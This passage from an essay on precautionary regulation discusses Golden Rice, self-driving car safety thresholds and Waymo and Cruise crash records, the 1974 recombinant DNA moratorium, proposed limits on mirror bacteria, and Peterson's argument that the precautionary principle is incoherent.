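The obvious alternative to requiring proof of harmlessness is to require the developer to show, to a stated level of confidence, that the new plant is no more dangerous than the one it replaces. Philippine regulators already ask for roughly this. They concluded that Golden Rice posed no greater risk than ordinary rice, apart from its intended difference, and the developer can test that claim by measuring nutrients, toxins and allergens in both.

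A comparison can miss a difference that nobody thought to measure, so the permit should name the harms that people have plausibly proposed, the test for each and the results that would cancel the permit. The state would then monitor the seed and withdraw it if necessary. The tests could be stricter when the possible damage is greater or recall is harder, and more lenient when the disease the crop would prevent is more severe, much as Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed for medicines. An engineered ornamental flower and a vitamin-enriched staple would face different tests, and an organism that could spread beyond recall would face a much stricter one. A rule that blocked crops because of unlisted harms would also have stopped most conventional ones, although Taleb would still object that nobody can list the harms that matter most.

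The European Union is moving partly towards this standard. Since a 2018 ruling by its Court of Justice, gene-edited plants, which usually have changes only to their own DNA, have needed the same authorisation as older engineered crops. In December 2025 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a law for "new genomic techniques". It would treat a plant much like a conventional one if ordinary breeding could have produced the same limited changes, unless those changes make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce an insecticide. Other edited plants would still need a risk assessment and authorisation. The old rules still govern edited crops in 2026, because the new ones would apply only two years after the law enters into force. The change would not help Golden Rice, because one of its added genes comes from a bacterium and the new law covers only genes that breeders could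 already have crossed into the plant.

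## Self-driving cars: how safe is safe enough to start

Regulators can judge a self-driving car against the human driver it would replace, much as Philippine officials compared Golden Rice with ordinary rice. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) puts deaths on the world's roads in 2025 at 1.16 million. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) that 36,640 people died on US roads that year, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. Another 16,750 died in the first half of 2026, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). A government that keeps self-driving cars off the road until they are nearly perfect accepts some of these deaths. How many depends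 on how fast the cars would have spread and how much safer they would have been.

### The cost of waiting for a nearly perfect car

In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017), who worked at the American research institute RAND, describe a model for estimating that number. Users enter assumptions about how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, how quickly self-driving cars will spread and improve, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model then calculates yearly road deaths with and without self-driving cars. Kalra and Groves did not try to predict any of the inputs.

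A simple estimate of the deaths self-driving cars would prevent in a year is the number that would otherwise occur, times the share of miles the cars drive, times the fraction by which they reduce deaths per mile. The table applies this formula to US road deaths in 2025.

| Share of miles | Cars 10% safer | Cars 75% safer | Cars 90% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37 | 275 | 330 |
| 10% | 370 | 2,700 | 3,300 |
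| 80% | 2,900 | 22,000 | 26,400 |

Cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver save few lives while they are rare, so the case for allowing them early depends on what happens later. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) shows this in its two main examples. In one, consumers can buy such cars from 2020. The cars are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, cover 80 per cent of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars. These spread faster, covering 80 per cent of miles after 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Nearly perfect cars exist by 2040 in both examples, so most of the difference comes from starting the slow replacement of the country's cars twenty years earlier.

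Kalra and Groves ran the model on 500 possible futures, comparing a 10 per cent threshold with thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes their finding that the 10 per cent threshold saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions, and in the long term under all of them. The stricter thresholds saved nearly as many lives only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

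It now looks less implausible. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and the technology has spread mainly through small fleets of robotaxis. By late 2023 Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 7.1 million miles without a human driver, and its own researchers estimated that it had about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo had improved a great deal with very little deployment. A rule requiring 75 per cent fewer injury crashes might have delayed deployment by a few years rather than twenty.

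That comparison is a little unfair to RAND. Waymo's robotaxis carry expensive sensors and work in a few mostly warm cities, while RAND modeled cars that anyone could buy and use anywhere. Waymo also could not show that it met any threshold until it had been allowed to drive millions of miles without anyone at the wheel. RAND paid for the research from gifts and its own income. It disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said that he had no influence on the work.

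### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below come from its published rates. The last column gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the result, which accounts for chance in Waymo's crash count but treats the human figure as exact.

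| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The figures for human drivers are less certain than they appear in the table. Waymo's researchers take them from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same cities, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raise the injury figure because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. The count of serious crashes could rise because it leaves out cases for which Waymo has not yet obtained a police report.

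Waymo's researchers published the method and earlier results in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of driverless and human crashes, reports that the largest reduction in Waymo's analysis of 56.7 million miles was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The 2026 study compares the mix of crash types, not crashes per mile, so it doesn't depend on a company's mileage figures. It found a pattern consistent with Waymo's, but the mix alone can't show how often the cars crash.

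Insurance claims provide another check, because people claim against Waymo only when they think it was liable. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury than human drivers. Compared with drivers of new cars with modern safety aids, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. But the reinsurer Swiss Re produced those figures with Waymo, so they are not independent either.

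Chen and Shladover (2024) used public data in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, and their results are less favorable to robotaxis. They counted all crashes in San Francisco, including minor ones, and found about 14 per million miles for Waymo and 15.5 for human Uber drivers. The difference is small, and Waymo's rate is based on only a million miles. However, robotaxi companies must report even slight contact, so the comparison is probably biased against them.

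The number of robotaxi crashes can rise even as the crash rate falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving automated vehicles in the United States fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The vehicles drove about 3.3 times as far, so the number of incidents nearly doubled, and newspaper readers would see more crashes even if each trip had become safer.

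Some people object that a lower total could hide a worse outcome for one group. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that saving car passengers at the expense of cyclists might be unethical even if fewer people died overall. Waymo's record gives no sign of such a trade-off. Its cars had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark, 86 per cent fewer with cyclists and 82 per cent fewer with motorcyclists.

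The choice of human benchmark matters more when the safety margin is small. About three in ten American road deaths involve a drunk driver, so a car only 10 per cent safer than the average driver might be more dangerous than a sober one. A careful driver who switched to such a car would then increase his own risk, even though the country would gain if drunk drivers switched too. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions comparing the cars with unimpaired drivers alone as a possible standard. Waymo's cars would have a better chance of meeting it than the first cars in RAND's early scenario.

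### Why the number of deaths is still unclear

At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had been involved in no deaths over that distance, then by the rule of thumb used for engineered crops, one could be 95 per cent confident that its death rate was below 3 in 271.3 million miles, or 1.11 per 100 million. This is almost exactly the national average, so even a record with no deaths would barely show that Waymo was no deadlier than human drivers.

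In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. Waymo was hardly to blame, but a count that ignores fault must include the crash, and that one death raises the limit to about 1.75 per 100 million miles. The national average is also a poor comparison for city streets, because it includes rural roads and freeways.

The best available evidence on deaths is therefore indirect. A car that avoids most serious injuries probably avoids most deaths too, but three serious crashes are too few to rule out a rare software fault that could kill people in a way few human errors do. A company usually has to show that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers to claim what engineers call a positive risk balance, and no company could show that before putting large numbers of cars on the road.

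### Trial without error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky criticized such demands in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He called the rule behind them "trial without error", meaning that nobody may try something new until they can guarantee that it will do no harm. He argued that people discover many dangers only by trying things, and that small trials reveal mistakes while they are still easy to correct. A society that forbids such trials keeps old dangers that it could have learned to reduce.

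Robotaxis fit this argument well. Cars on real streets encounter situations that no one has recorded or imagined, and simulations can't include those. When engineers correct a mistake, they can update every car in the fleet, whereas human drivers have to learn one at a time. Researchers can also learn by testing during a delay, but a delay would not have supplied 271 million miles of evidence from real streets.

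Wildavsky's argument has a limit, because people can learn from errors only if the errors are small, quickly noticed and correctable. The political theorist Robert Goodin had already made this point about nuclear power. Two investigations of Waymo in 2026 show why each of these conditions matters.

On 23 January a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA the same day. The company said its car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*. This error was survivable and the company noticed it at once. But Waymo's comparison assumes the human would also have been driving at 17 miles an hour, and a careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars outside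 a school might have been going slower.

The other investigation concerns school buses, which American drivers must not pass while children are getting on or off. After Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed buses at these times, the company installed new software across its fleet by 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were on. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

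In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the software fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents, but it apparently still hadn't corrected the fault a year after noticing it. Shared software can spread a correction through the fleet quickly, but it also puts the same fault in every car.

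### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had a much worse failure. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

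Cruise's staff soon knew about the dragging, but the company left it out of its statements to the press and did not mention it aloud when it met officials. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had meant to inform officials by showing them a video of the crash, but poor internet connections sometimes interrupted it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars.

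Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis that December.

Chen and Shladover found that even before the crash, Cruise's driverless cars had about 59 crashes per million miles under its test permit and 64 under its commercial one, or about 45 crashes in 750,000 miles. The Uber drivers in their comparison would have had about 12 over the same distance. Stricter reporting rules may explain some of that gap, but they don't explain why Cruise crashed more often than Waymo, which had to follow the same rules. If regulators had tied permits to crash rates, they could have held Cruise back without stopping Waymo.

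Cruise's conduct also exposes a weakness in Wildavsky's argument. Other people can learn from an error only if whoever made it reports it, and a company whose permit is at risk has a reason not to. Regulators who allow a trial on public roads therefore need the power to demand the full data and to stop the trial if they do not get it.

### Whether an early disaster causes more delay than caution

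Some supporters of self-driving cars want a cautious start to protect the technology from a backlash. Kalra herself warned in RAND's article that a backlash after one crash "could grind the industry to a halt" and lead to the most deaths in the end. She thought the right threshold was probably between just better than average and nearly perfect.

The Cruise crash did not have that effect. Cruise lost the trust of its regulators, but California let Waymo continue, and Waymo has driven most of its miles since then. In annual surveys by AAA, the American motorists' association, about two-thirds of drivers said they were afraid of fully self-driving cars, both before the crash and a few months after it. Similarly, after one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber sold its self-driving division two years later, but other companies carried on.

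Japan's experience with nuclear reactors is a reason not to be too confident. After an accident at one company's plant, every other company's reactors sat idle for years, partly because the government made all of them qualify again. California, by contrast, acted against Cruise for its own conduct, and could compare it with another operator that had a better record. If Cruise had been the only company, or if the injured woman had died, officials might have stopped driverless cars altogether.

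So fear of a backlash is a good reason for a company to expand slowly and report its crashes fully, but it doesn't justify waiting for near perfection. If self-driving cars did all of America's driving and were 90 per cent safer than people, they would still kill about ten people a day. Some of those deaths would look as senseless as the dragging in San Francisco, and the victims would be much easier to picture than the people the cars had saved.

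## Moratoria called by scientists: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Learning by trial and error works for robotaxis partly because a company can take a faulty car off the road, but nobody can recall a bacterium that has escaped and begun to multiply. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked scientists everywhere, themselves included, to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different organisms. Fifty years later another group asked that nobody build bacteria from mirror-image molecules. Both groups feared a speculative harm and included people who had wanted to do the work.

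### The letter and the conference

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, described a plan to put DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, worried that the bacteria might carry tumour genes into people. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that Berg was indignant but gave up putting the DNA into *E. coli*. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much simpler way to join genes, and scientists began phoning Berg for materials to use in experiments whose risks they had not considered.

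In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. Every laboratory observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

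About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but now wanted to lift the moratorium, with or without new rules. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts how Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned that regulating risks nobody could quantify might bring the police into the laboratory. Lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident.

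Most participants accepted a compromise. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues proposed four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with airlocks and showers. Scientists would match the level to the estimated risk, starting with strict rules and adjusting them as they learned more. They would still defer a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

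The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued detailed rules in June 1976. The rules set levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a separate scale for the bacteria, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, scientists had to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* of which only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals. Like the minister's licence for a single hospital, the rules let people gather evidence while limiting the damage from a mistake.

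By February 1978 Berg counted more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment. The NIH relaxed its rules in January 1979, and a year later it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest containment level. In October 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria, the first drug produced with recombinant DNA.

### Responsible delay or needless alarm

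Watson came to regard the moratorium as a "silly emotional response" and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. He was right about the hazard, and by the usual definition the moratorium was a false alarm. Berg (2004) acknowledges in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented danger to public health.

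The precautions also did fairly little harm. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of the controversy, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that Asilomar and the rules set the research back by two or three years at most. Diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so a delay to the human version probably caused few deaths. Watson could answer that a late start may also have delayed later drugs that had no substitute. But Berg recalls that useful products took longer than expected because manipulating genes was difficult, which suggests that the rules were not always the cause of delays.

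Berg's main defence is that scientists gained the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves. This is plausible but hard to test, because the alarm also caused political trouble. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for its own three-month moratorium after the mayor asked whether Harvard's work was "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream". Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate the research, none of which became law. David Baltimore, who had signed the letter, believes "things would have been a lot worse" without the pause. Watson thought the scientists had brought the trouble on themselves.

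### The value of waiting

The outcome does not settle whether the pause was reasonable in 1974. That year, the American economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry in France, published the standard argument for the value of waiting before an irreversible step. Wesseler and Zilberman later used this argument in their model of Golden Rice.

Suppose a line of research is worth 100 if it is safe, but has a 5 per cent chance of doing 1,000 of damage that nobody can undo. Starting now is worth 95 − 50, or 45, on average, while abandoning the research is worth nothing. But suppose scientists can wait a year, losing 10 whatever the result, and find out for certain whether the research is safe. If they go ahead only when it is, waiting is worth 95 − 10, or 85, on average, which is 40 more than starting now.

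The next three rows of the table each change one assumption.

| Situation | Start now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 45 | 85 |
| Scientists can stop the damage at 100 | 90 | 85 |
| The year has only a 10% chance of giving an answer | 45 | 40 |
| Waiting costs 60 | 45 | 35 |

Waiting loses if the harm is easy to stop, if people learn too slowly or if the delay is expensive. In the third row, scientists who still have no answer after a year go ahead, because starting is still worth 45 on average. For research that looks worth starting, one more year's wait pays only if

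chance of getting an answer × chance of harm × size of harm > cost of waiting

The first moratorium did well on this test. It lasted seven months and delayed no existing treatment, and scientists could learn a good deal in that time by asking the right people. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, later regretted that the biologists had not consulted more experts on infection. He explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that these experts knew how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to become an epidemic germ.

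The case for the strict rules that followed is weaker. In his memoir Fredrickson writes that they "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". To find out whether bacteria carrying a virus's DNA could infect an animal, someone had to make the bacteria and give them to animals. When NIH scientists planned such a test with a mouse virus, an opponent sued to stop it and lost in March 1978. The calculation above assumes that a year of waiting produces evidence, but a ban can prevent the experiments that would supply it.

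### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Recombinant DNA was still easy to control in 1974. Only a few laboratories used it, and the NIH could enforce rules by withholding grants. Six years later, investors were buying shares in Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, and a worldwide ban would have been much harder to impose. A moratorium is an attempt to escape the dilemma by keeping a technology easy to control while researchers study its effects. This works best when they can do so without building the technology.

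Someone also has to end the moratorium. The 1974 letter provided for this by calling for a meeting within months, which was Watson's idea. The 1976 rules promised frequent revision but contained no procedure for it. Fredrickson writes that they needed changes within six months yet stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. The NIH's advisers began work on a new version in January 1977, and it took effect two years later, after public hearings, an environmental assessment and 170 letters of comment. Walters thinks the lack of a revision procedure may have been a bigger problem than the strictness of the original rules, because any proposal to change them looked like a violation.

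A temporary restriction can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should because, as at the FDA, the official who lifts it will be blamed for an accident, while hardly anyone will notice the discoveries the restriction prevents. An expiry date helps, because those who want to keep the restriction must then argue for it again. The 1979 rules included a procedure for continually revising them, and even for abolishing them.

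### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms of all these molecules. It could not evolve from existing life, because every molecule would have to flip at once. But chemists can already make large mirror proteins and long pieces of mirror DNA.

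Some biologists once hoped to make a whole mirror organism. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the Harvard geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis expected that such an organism would neither affect other life nor catch its diseases, so it would be safe to use in experiments and industry. In December 2024, Church and 37 other scientists argued that this same separation from ordinary life could make it extraordinarily dangerous.

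Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, explain how mirror bacteria might cause harm. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. It recognises them largely by the shape of their molecules, so it might miss a mirror bacterium. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells normally display to identify an invader, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply inside a person, an animal or a plant until it killed its host. In soil and water, the viruses that infect other bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to eat it. It would not starve, because *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form.

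Golden Rice's opponents never described in comparable detail how the crop could cause ruin. But nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, and any step in the argument could fail. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, the bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. British government advisers have pointed out that its reversed molecules might also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. But *Microbial Primer* argues that it would not need a germ's usual means of causing disease, because unchecked growth inside the body would be dangerous enough.

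Adamala and colleagues don't think containment would solve the problem. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but someone else could remove that safeguard fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. The benefits given up would also be small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

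They therefore want funders and governments to rule out projects to create mirror life unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They would also ban making a full set of mirror genes, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell. They propose no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which could become drugs that last longer in the body.

A 299-page technical report accompanied the Science paper, and the signatories organised international meetings to discuss both. kz24.news reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that self-replicating mirror cells could be catastrophic in some scenarios, and that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September. Mirror bacteria are still hypothetical. In 2024 the signatories thought they were at least a decade away, and two of them, writing for Think Global Health, gave a range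 of 10 to 30 years. In June 2026 some scientists were still pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*

The dispute is mainly about how much related research to restrict, rather than about the bacterium itself. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, one of the signatories, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" nobody should create it. But *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that the discussion has focused on the dangers and neglected the opportunities. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms were a remote prospect and that broad restrictions could obstruct useful research. The mirror ribosome is a difficult case because ribosomes assemble proteins, so a mirror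 one could make drugs more cheaply, but it would also bring scientists much closer to making a mirror cell.

Waiting to build a complete mirror organism is easy to justify. The possible harm is irreversible, delay sacrifices little, and scientists can still learn a lot by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins. If the benefit is 100 units and the harm is a million, a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm cancels the benefit. But anyone can make this calculation favor waiting by imagining a large enough disaster, so the case depends on the evidence for each step leading to the harm.

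The ban on mirror bacteria could easily become permanent, because experiments on separate molecules may never show how a whole bacterium would behave. Permanence matters less here than it did in 1974, when a permanent ban on recombinant DNA would have deprived the world of human insulin and much of modern biology. The world would lose little without mirror bacteria if other methods can supply the same drugs, but it might lose considerably more if the ban also covered mirror ribosomes.

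### Why few people called them Luddites

Watson accused his colleagues of being emotional and paranoid, but "Luddite" was not the usual insult for Berg or the mirror-life group. One explanation is that scientists who suspend their own experiments don't look hostile to science. Berg thinks this is why the public trusted them. He and his colleagues regarded much of the later alarm among politicians as hysteria, but the review board in Cambridge spent months visiting laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and the city then adopted rules much like the NIH's.

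The scientists' motives were partly self-interested. At Asilomar they wanted to show that they could regulate themselves, and Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method during the moratorium. Experts are more likely than others to know whether a danger is plausible, and people who give up something of their own are usually sincere. But they can still be wrong about the size of the risk, as Berg's letter shows.

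Both groups also asked for narrow bans. The 1974 letter covered two types of experiment, and the mirror-life proposal would still allow most mirror chemistry. Asking for a narrow ban is good evidence that someone doesn't dislike technology as such. The Philippine court's original freeze was much broader, covering every new application for an engineered organism.

The scientists who called for these pauses probably avoided the charge of Luddism mainly because the pauses gave up little present benefit. No patient in 1974 was taking a drug made with recombinant DNA, and no patient today needs a mirror bacterium, so nobody could point to people dying because of the pause. If bacteria had already been making the only available insulin, a halt would have killed diabetics, and Berg's position at Stanford would not have protected him from the charge. AI researchers who want to pause their own field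 can expect a harsher reception because millions of people already use what they make.

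## Whether a rule of precaution can be consistent

A ban on mirror bacteria is easy to defend because the world gives up little by not making them. Most bans require giving up more, so their supporters need a rule for deciding when a danger justifies the loss. Several philosophers have argued that no precautionary rule can do this without contradicting itself or another principle that sensible people accept.

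Suppose a government must ban or permit a new technology. Banning it brings a certain loss of 10. Permitting it brings a gain of 100 if all goes well, but has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000. The expected value of permitting it is 100 × (1 − *p*) − 10,000 × *p*, or 100 − 10,100*p*, which exceeds −10 when *p* is below about 1.09 per cent. A government that maximises expected value therefore permits the technology if *p* is 1 per cent and bans it if *p* is 2 per cent. A government that follows maximin compares only the worst outcomes, −10 and −10,000, and bans the technology even if *p* is one in a billion.

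Suppose the ban has a tiny chance, *q*, of ending in an equal catastrophe, perhaps because another country develops the technology in secret and with fewer safeguards. Both options then have the same worst outcome, so maximin can't decide between them. The usual tie-breaker is to compare the next-worst outcomes, which are −10 under the ban and 100 under permission. By that test, the government should permit the technology even if *p* is 50 per cent and *q* is one in a billion. The most cautious rule thus leads to a reckless choice because of one far-fetched scenario. The same scenario has little effect on expected value. A *q* of 0.1 per cent raises the break-even point for *p* from 1.09 to 1.19 per cent.

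### Peterson's theorem

A more sensible precautionary rule would consider how likely each option is to end in catastrophe. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) that this does not work either. He listed conditions that any reasonable decision rule should meet and proved two theorems to show that no version of the precautionary principle can meet them all.

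The table gives the four conditions of the more powerful theorem. "Fatal" means bad enough to call for precaution, and L(X) is the likelihood that option X ends fatally. The theorem requires only that these likelihoods can be ranked, not given numerical values. X ≻ Y means X is better than Y, X ~ Y means they are equally good, and X ≿ Y means X is at least as good as Y. X(s) is the outcome of X if the world is in state s.

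| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Of two options that could end equally badly, the one less likely to end fatally is better | If L(X) > L(Y), then Y ≻ X |
| Archimedes | A lower chance of a fatal outcome can exactly make up for a worse chance of ordinary benefits | For some X and Y with L(X) > L(Y), X ~ Y |
| Dominance | An option that turns out at least as well whatever happens is not worse | If X(s) ≥ Y(s) for every s, then not Y ≻ X |
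| Total order | Any two options are comparable, and the comparisons are transitive | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X; if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z |

To see the conflict, suppose the government can license the technology at six scales. The smallest licence has a 10 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that loses 10,000, and otherwise changes nothing. Each larger licence adds 10 percentage points to the chance of the gain and 0.1 points to the chance of the catastrophe, so the largest has a 60 per cent chance of the gain and a 0.6 per cent chance of the catastrophe. The expected value is zero at every scale.

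A government that accepts this rate of exchange between benefit and danger considers the two smallest licences equally good, and Archimedes requires that such a pair exist. But under Precaution the smallest licence is better, because it is less likely to end in catastrophe. These judgments contradict each other, so the government has to give up one of the conditions. Peterson concluded that it should give up Precaution, because he considered the others fundamental to rational choice.

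Peterson's 2006 wording of Precaution applies only when the fatal outcomes are not negligibly unlikely and one option is "sufficiently" more likely to cause them. A defender could therefore say that a difference of 0.5 points is sufficient and one of 0.1 points is not. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) shows that the contradiction still arises. Each licence is at least as good as the next smaller one, because the extra benefit makes up for the extra danger. By transitivity, the largest is at least as good as the smallest. But the largest is more dangerous than the smallest by 0.5 points, so under Precaution it is worse.

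A defender could instead set a ceiling on risk, say 0.5 per cent, and object only to options above it. Stefánsson shows that this rule can respect transitivity but may prevent a regulator from judging products one at a time. Six chemicals with a 0.1 per cent risk each would pass individually, but approving all six would carry a risk of about 0.6 per cent and fail, even if the chemicals did not interact. To avoid this, he argues, the regulator would have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever submit. A running total would be more practical, but the regulator would then refuse the sixth chemical only because its maker applied last.

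### Whether the theorem refutes precaution

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepted Peterson's logic but rejected his premises. One of his objections is that people must list outcomes before they can rank them, and precaution may matter most when they can't. Nobody would have listed ozone damage as an effect of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, before chemists understood how CFCs cause it.

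Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that the theorem assumes only that the outcomes and likelihoods have an order, which the decision-maker need not know but might discover with more information. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, accepted this for likelihoods. The theorem is still little help in deciding what to do when nobody knows what might go wrong, but Stefánsson points out that nobody has yet written a plausible, precise rule for that situation, cautious or otherwise.

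Boyer-Kassem also objects to the wording of Precaution, because Peterson's formal version compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In Boyer-Kassem's example, a team can repair a leak at a nuclear plant in two ways. To add some numbers, suppose the first method kills the team if a valve fails, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening. The second kills the team if any of five devices explodes. Each device has a 4 per cent chance of exploding, and no two can explode together, so the total risk is 20 per cent. Peterson's version compares 10 per cent with 4 per cent and so recommends the second method, although it is twice as likely to kill the team.

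Peterson answered that it is better to treat the five explosions as a single possibility. Boyer-Kassem replied that if the explosions had different effects, it would be unclear which to combine. Stefánsson avoids the problem by applying Precaution only when each option has one possible fatal outcome, as with the six licences. This is a fair test of the principle, because a rule that leads to bad choices in simple cases can't be right in general.

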